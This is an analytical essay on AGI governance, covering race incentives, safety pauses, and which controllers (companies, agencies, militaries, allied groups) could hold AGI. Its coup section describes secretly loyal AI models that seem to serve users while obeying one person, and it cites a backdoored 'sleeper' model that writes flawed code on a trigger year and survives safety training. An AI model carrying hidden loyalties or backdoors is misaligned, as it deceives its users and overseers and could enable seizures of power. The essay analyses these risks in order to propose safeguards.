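The race model predicts that a company with a short lead will cut its precautions. But in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both briefly paused some of their training for safety reasons, and OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

The short pauses set developers back very little. At the recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, a developer that pauses for two weeks falls behind by about half a point. In six months it would fall behind by 7 points, which was the gap in April between OpenAI, in first place, and Moonshot, in fifth. A company can therefore pause for a few weeks and keep its position, but it would lose the lead if it alone paused for half a year.

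Investors tolerated the training pauses too, judging by Anthropic's share sale in November, but they might be less patient with a pause that reduced sales. OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence of restraint than the pauses, because the company gave up a product it could have sold. But it replaced the model within weeks, so it probably lost little revenue.

OpenAI's pauses also followed accidents, such as the Hugging Face breach. Companies have commercial reasons to respond to accidents, which may bring investigations, lawsuits and nervous customers. These reasons are much weaker for a catastrophe that hasn't happened yet. A company's owners can't lose more than the company is worth, so an accident that cost the world $10 trillion would cost Anthropic's owners at most $1.5 trillion, based on the price of its share sale.

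Both companies have also asked for rules that would bind their competitors, OpenAI in its call for national regulation and Anthropic in its draft bill. Sceptics can point out that large companies cope with regulation more easily than small ones. A more innocent reason, based on the race model, is that both teams can gain if both have to be safe. In the first example above, with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.8, a law forcing both teams to be completely safe would slow them both down without changing their order. The leader's payoff would rise from 0.25 to 1 and the follower's from 0.05 to 0.2, so a company can sensibly want such a law even if it would refuse to take the same precautions alone.

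An American law wouldn't bind Chinese companies, but they trail American companies by roughly five to eight months. If the American companies all paused development for three months, they would probably still be ahead afterwards. They could use their lead this way without merging, provided the government could check that none of them was secretly continuing.

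## What changes when a company, an army or a group of states controls AGI

An AGI that always did what its controller wanted could still do great harm. A company could use it to take over whole industries, and a president could use it to stay in office for life. The likelihood of such abuses depends on the controller's goals and on who could stop the controller.

| | Company | National civilian agency | Armed force or intelligence service | Group of states |
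|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Revenue, sometimes alongside a mission in its charter | Whatever the law and the government of the day set, such as science or energy | Deterring or defeating enemies | Whatever the members can agree on |
| Who can remove its leaders | The board, or whoever holds most of the votes | The president or a minister | The president or a minister | The member governments |
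| Who sees its decisions | Managers, some staff, auditors | Officials, legislators, partly the public | Cleared officials and a few legislators | Officials from every member |
| Protection of weights | Probably the weakest | Good if it adopts military standards | Probably the strongest | Good, but more people have access |
| Likely reaction of rivals | Copying and theft | Suspicion | Alarm, perhaps a crash programme | Less fear among members, suspicion outside |

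Unlike an elected president, the founders who control some companies cannot be voted out by anyone else. Mark Zuckerberg holds more than half of the votes at Meta, and Google's two founders together hold just over half at its parent company. Other shareholders could object to how either company used AGI, but the founders could outvote them.

A civilian AGI agency could still end up making what the armed forces ask for. In 1947 the United States moved its nuclear weapons programme from the army to the civilian Atomic Energy Commission, after scientists had campaigned against military control. Even so, by 1960 the country had more than 18,000 nuclear weapons.

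*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) uses RAND's five-level scale for the protection of model weights. Belfield wrote that in 2024 no AI company had reached level three, at which a company can probably stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees. Stopping a determined state takes level four or five. Companies have had two years to improve since, but reaching the top levels would change how they work. Staff might have to disclose their finances, ask permission to attend foreign conferences and work in windowless rooms without their phones, and some would leave.

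Agencies that already work this way still have leaks. In 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools from the NSA. Within weeks, North Korean hackers used one of them in an attack that disrupted hospitals across Britain.

A rival government would care more about who could use the system against it than about who employs the researchers. China might feel less threatened by an AGI that an American company sold worldwide than by one in a Pentagon data centre. But the difference would shrink if Chinese leaders believed the US president could order the company to help the government.

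### How AI could remove the need for willing people

Rulers have always needed other people to carry out their orders. On 3 December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the parliament. Many of the soldiers held back, enough legislators got inside to vote against the decree, and Yoon withdrew it after about six hours.

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-enabled coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove a check on rulers, which is their need for other people's cooperation. They focus on systems that outperform the best human experts at skills a coup requires, such as strategic planning, weapons design and hacking. If AI also replaced soldiers and civil servants, a ruler could rule with very few supporters. Strikes would also lose force, because machines could do the strikers' jobs.

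Suppose a plot needs $n$ people, and each has an independent 5% chance of refusing and exposing it. The chance that nobody does is $0.95^n$, which for fifty people and for five people is

$$0.95^{50} \approx 0.08 \qquad\qquad 0.95^{5} \approx 0.77$$

People watch what others do before they take sides, so their decisions aren't independent. A plot can therefore collapse after one refusal, or succeed because each person thinks the others have already joined. Even so, a plot that needs fewer people is much easier to carry out.

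AI would also make it easier to stay in power afterwards. In 1989 East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff, one for every 180 inhabitants, and even more informers than staff. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) finds that AI greatly reduces the cost and labour of surveillance on this scale, and notes that police departments in the United States already use software to predict crime.

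Davidson and his co-authors describe three routes to a coup:

- **Singular loyalty.** A leader openly replaces people with AI that answers only to that leader. A president could insist, for example, that military robots obey the commander-in-chief without checking whether an order is legal.
- **Secret loyalty.** Someone trains a model to serve one person while it appears to serve its users and the law. A chief executive could tell an AI workforce to build this loyalty into the next generation of models, which would pass it on to later ones, until the armed forces bought one.
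- **Exclusive access.** A few people keep the most capable AI for themselves and use it to plan, persuade, hack or design weapons faster than anyone else can respond.

Plotters could combine these, and they might not need to control the whole army. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the other forces stayed out of the way. Davidson applies this to military AI in an AXRP interview, *46 - Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025). If 10% of a country's military AI were loyal to a plotter and the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis, that could be enough for a coup.

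In 2024 a team led by Anthropic reported that it had built a crude hidden behaviour into a model, which wrote secure code when told the year was 2023 and inserted flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour, which shows that such training can also miss a hidden loyalty, though one that survived years of military testing would be far harder to create.

### Company heads and heads of state

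A company head has exclusive access to the best AI by default, while a president would have to intervene in its development to get that access. But a company head who made the AI loyal to them personally would have to keep that secret. Davidson told the AXRP podcast that a hidden loyalty might be discovered years later, if someone had stored the model's weights and a better test became available. Employees might also run their own tests or find suspicious training data.

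Getting the loyalty into the armed forces would be harder still. An automated military would use hundreds of different systems, many of them specialised, and a company would need ultimate control of enough of them. Military security staff already look for Chinese tampering and might find the company's.

Davidson knows of no case in which a weapons manufacturer used its own products to stage a coup. He points out that soldiers operate the weapons and that armed forces buy from several suppliers. Autonomous weapons wouldn't need the soldiers, and if one AI developer pulled far ahead, the armed forces might buy from it alone. On Metaculus, 59 people had put the chance that an AI company will be a military power five years after AGI at 6% by late 2025, on a question written by will_aldred (2024), *Five years after AGI, will an AI company be a military power?*

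A head of state could do much of this in public. The US president is commander-in-chief, so an order that military robots obey the president would sound like the ordinary chain of command. Davidson thinks the Constitution was clearly meant to limit such power, but he isn't confident that its text would forbid a loyal robot army. A president who had one would need to shoot few people, because it would be enough to clear each protest, ignore each inconvenient law and dismiss each official who refused.

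Davidson sees reasons to fear a coup by either a head of state or the head of a company. The head of state looks like the greater danger in a country that is automating its armed forces, because a president has to win a political fight, while a company head has to keep up a deception for years.

A national AGI project could combine both dangers. In a fictional scenario by Davidson and his co-authors, the US government puts all frontier AI development under one director in 2030. The director replaces the researchers with AI that answers only to him, then builds a secret loyalty into everything the project makes, including the army's drones. When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, combat robots surround the White House.

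The story illustrates a real risk of merging the companies, although it isn't evidence that events will unfold this way. At the moment, a president who wanted to seize power with AI would need a company's help, and a company head would need access to the armed forces. The director of a national project would have both the AI and that access.

### Objections to the coup argument

Almost everyone would lose from such a coup, including most politicians, generals and rich people, so one might expect them to prevent it. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, called this the strongest objection in a December 2025 interview with Qureshi. She replied that AI might advance faster than institutions can respond, that people might mistake a permanent seizure of power for ordinary corruption, and that some of the elite might accept a share of the profits.

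Her replies work best if AI improves very quickly. If the change took ten years, courts, legislators and rival companies would have time to get good AI of their own, which is one of her recommendations.

Hadshar also thinks power could become concentrated without a coup. If AI did nearly all the work, governments could live on revenue from the AI industry, and citizens would have neither taxes nor labour to withhold. Some oil-rich states already have this problem. Elections might continue, while parties used biased AI to pick the candidates and a small group made the important decisions. Norway, however, remained a democracy after it found oil, probably because it already had strong institutions. The strength of a country's institutions when AGI arrives may therefore matter as much as the technology.

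Daniel Filan, who interviewed Davidson, suggested that a company head would be afraid to build a secretly loyal model, because a model that can hide its loyalty from everyone else might also be hiding another goal from its maker. Davidson answered that the company could have private tests that the model had never learned to pass. He conceded that a plotter would have to spread the model widely and quickly, so anyone who seriously worried about losing control of it would hesitate.

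*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that AI will make authoritarian states less secure, because laws rely partly on the threat of punishment, which doesn't deter AI agents, and because automating the economy would leave many citizens jobless and angry. An obedient AGI would remove the worry about disloyal agents. Citizens would still be angry, but they could no longer go on strike, and they would face machines that don't hesitate as the South Korean soldiers did.

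### Safeguards

Some safeguards are technical. Outside auditors can examine models for secret loyalties, and developers can log what their AI does. Davidson suggests that developers separate the staff who shape a model's behaviour from those who test it, because anyone who can see the tests can train a model to pass them. Developers also need strong defences against hackers. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that a cyberattack on an automated army could disable it or give the attacker control of it.

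Other proposals would spread access to AI. Hadshar wants legislators, judges and investigative journalists to have frontier AI, so that the executive isn't the only branch of government with good advice. If the armed forces bought AI from several developers, a hidden loyalty in one company's systems wouldn't affect the whole military.

The most direct safeguard against a robot army is to train military AI to refuse illegal orders, as human soldiers are supposed to. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic shows how hard this could be. If the September ruling that let the Pentagon blacklist the company stands, few suppliers will want to build in refusals the department hasn't asked for. A law specifying which orders a machine must refuse would be better than leaving the choice to each company, but Congress might have to pass it against the president's wishes.

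Safeguards against a coup can also help someone carry one out. One reader of *AI-enabled coups* warned that leaders might put their own allies in charge of AI laboratories in the name of preventing a coup. Hadshar worries that a measure aimed at one kind of plotter could make another more likely to succeed. For instance, an audit that reports only to the president helps protect the president from the company, but doesn't protect anyone else if the president is the plotter. Audits should therefore report to more than one body, including at least one outside the executive.

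### Are elected governments more legitimate than companies?

Belfield calls a project legitimate if people widely accept its process as fair and it spreads its benefits broadly. He thinks AGI could change society so much that building it requires democratic consent. On that view, an elected government has an advantage over a company like Google, because voters chose the government and can remove it.

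Voters have less control over a government AGI programme if it is secret. Belfield notes that the US government put much of the Manhattan Project's money into a secret account and hid it from Congress, the cabinet and the vice president. A handful of congressional leaders learned of the bomb in 1944, but Harry Truman received a full briefing only after he became president in April 1945. There was no public debate about building or using the bomb. Voters had elected the people in charge but couldn't approve or reject the project because they didn't know about it.

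Telling a few legislators about a secret AGI programme doesn't provide enough oversight if they can't act on what they know. In March 2013 Senator Ron Wyden, who sat on the intelligence committee, publicly asked the director of national intelligence whether the NSA collected data on millions of Americans. The director said no. Wyden knew this was false, but secrecy rules kept him from saying so, and the public found out only when Edward Snowden leaked NSA documents that June. Legislators overseeing a secret AGI programme would need their own technical staff and a way to stop its funding without first winning a public argument.

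Anthropic and OpenAI are both public-benefit corporations under Delaware law, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' profits. But the public that is supposed to benefit has no vote and can't enforce this duty in court. Only shareholders can sue, and at a listed company they need to hold 2% of the shares or $2 million worth.

Anthropic set up a trust, whose members own no shares in the company, to choose some of its directors. That gives the company's leaders someone to answer to besides investors, but the public doesn't choose the trustees.

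In November 2023, the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI, and had a duty to humanity, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he was back within five days. The board's legal power had little effect without the staff's support. If AI had been doing most of the staff's work, their threat would have mattered much less, and the outcome would have depended on whether the board or Altman controlled the AI.

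Legitimacy also depends on whether a government obeys the courts. In 1861 Chief Justice Roger Taney ruled that President Lincoln couldn't, on his own authority, suspend the right to challenge imprisonment in court. Lincoln ignored the ruling, and the army kept holding the prisoner in the case. American judges rely on marshals to carry out their orders, and the marshals work for the Justice Department, which is part of the executive branch. A court's power therefore depends on officials who think they ought to comply, and if a president replaced them with AI, it would depend on what the AI had been instructed to do.

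A company that follows court orders would be a more legitimate controller of AGI than an elected government that ignores them. Elections would be the only remaining check on such a government, and it might not respect the result. But an elected government has a better claim than a company as long as legislators can see what it's doing and judges can stop it.

Even an elected government can claim to represent only its own citizens. About 96% of the world's people can't vote in American elections, but an American AGI could affect all of them. This is the main moral argument for putting a group of states in control of AGI.

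### The US-led allied partnership

Belfield proposes that the United States, allied democracies and leading Western companies develop frontier AI together. The allies would include Britain, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. He ranks this partnership against a private project and a US national project on seven criteria.

| Criterion | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimate: people accept it as fair | Allied | National | Private |
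| Secure: thieves can't get the weights | National | Allied | Private |
| Safe: it tests its AI thoroughly before use | Allied | National | Private |
| Non-adversarial: it doesn't provoke a harmful race | Allied | Private | National |
| Peaceful: it doesn't provoke a war | Allied | Private | National |
| Hard to misuse: its controller can't easily turn it on citizens | Allied | Private | National |
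| Feasible: it could really happen | Private | National | Allied |

If each first place counts as one point, each second as two and each third as three, the allied project has the lowest and so best total, 10, while the private and national projects tie at 16. But feasibility should count for more than each of the other six criteria, because a project that never starts can't meet any of them. The ranks are also Belfield's own judgements, which he presents as a contribution to a debate.

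He models the partnership on the F-35 fighter, which an American company builds with money and parts from allies. The partnership would order the next generation of chips in advance, train a pilot model and expand if that went well. Later, chipmakers would sell their best chips first, or only, to the partnership, so companies would have to join to stay at the frontier.

Belfield considers giving each state a veto, giving each state one vote, and weighting votes by money. He expects the US government to reject all three because they risk deadlock or the US being outvoted. The US government would probably make the decisions, and allies could complain or leave.

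This weakens the claim that the partnership would be the least prone to misuse. The data centres would be in the United States under American guards. An ally that left after the model was finished would leave the weights behind, and a president who wanted to misuse them could still do so. Knowing about a decision would give allies much less power than being able to stop it, but their involvement would still make plans harder to keep secret. Belfield is probably right that China would fear a surprise attack less if several governments had to know about it.

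Another idea in the same paper is to design chips that could start a large training run only after every partner had approved it with a cryptographic key, which would give each ally a real veto. Chipmakers would first have to develop the feature and build it into their products. It would also need to cover the use of finished models, because a veto on training doesn't restrict a model that already exists.

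The main reason the partnership doesn't exist is that the United States doesn't need it yet. Belfield expected frontier AI to become too expensive for nearly all companies, which would make governments and allies useful as funders, but American companies have so far found the money themselves. In a partnership, these companies would also have to give up some of their independence and profits, and allies would have to pay for a system that Washington could withhold from them.

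### A CERN for AI, and a looser alternative

CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, is the usual model for an AGI project that states would control more equally. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 to share the cost of machines that none of them could easily afford alone. Each member state has one vote on CERN's council.

CERN's founding rules bar it from military work and require it to publish its results, and both rules would be very hard to apply to AGI. An AGI would have military uses whatever its founders intended, and publishing its weights would make those uses available to every army in the world. Keeping the weights secret would make the laboratory much more like a weapons programme. CERN's yearly budget is also only roughly $1.5 billion, about what Anthropic spent on computing every month in the first half of 2026.

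A CERN-like AGI laboratory would need tens of billions of dollars a year, strict security, a supply of mostly American-designed chips, and members that trusted one another with the result. The European Commission's planned AI gigafactories, which it has compared to CERN, would share computers among many users rather than build one system.

Including China would do the most to reduce fear of the laboratory, but it would also make agreement hardest. In 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to own or manage all dangerous nuclear activities. The Americans wanted inspections in place before they gave up their bombs, the Soviets wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the plan failed. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024) finds that nuclear-style governance may suit AI if it poses serious risks, takes substantial resources to acquire and use, and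 depends on physical assets that states can monitor. Frontier AI now takes enormous resources, and its data centres are visible. But governments don't agree on how serious the risks are, and a trained model's weights are hard to monitor because they fit on a few disks.

Hadshar is wary of putting all AI development in one institution, even an international one. She told Qureshi that she and the philosopher William MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, an organisation that states set up in 1964 to run communications satellites. Intelsat bought its satellites from private manufacturers. Members' votes depended on how much they invested, so the United States began with more than half of the votes. An AI version would set the rules and give contracts to several competing developers. No single director would control all the AI, and if one developer built a secret loyalty into its system,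 the others' systems could help expose it.

This looks like the most practical of the shared designs, because the companies could stay separate and the United States could keep the largest vote. But the United States would have to accept limits on companies it can already deal with alone. In the 1960s it had a practical reason to share, because an international satellite link needs ground stations at both ends. An AGI in Texas would work without a foreign partner. The nearest equivalent to the ground stations is the supply of chips, which depends on Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories. The Netherlands and Taiwan could in principle demand a say over AGI in return, but both rely on the United States for their defence.
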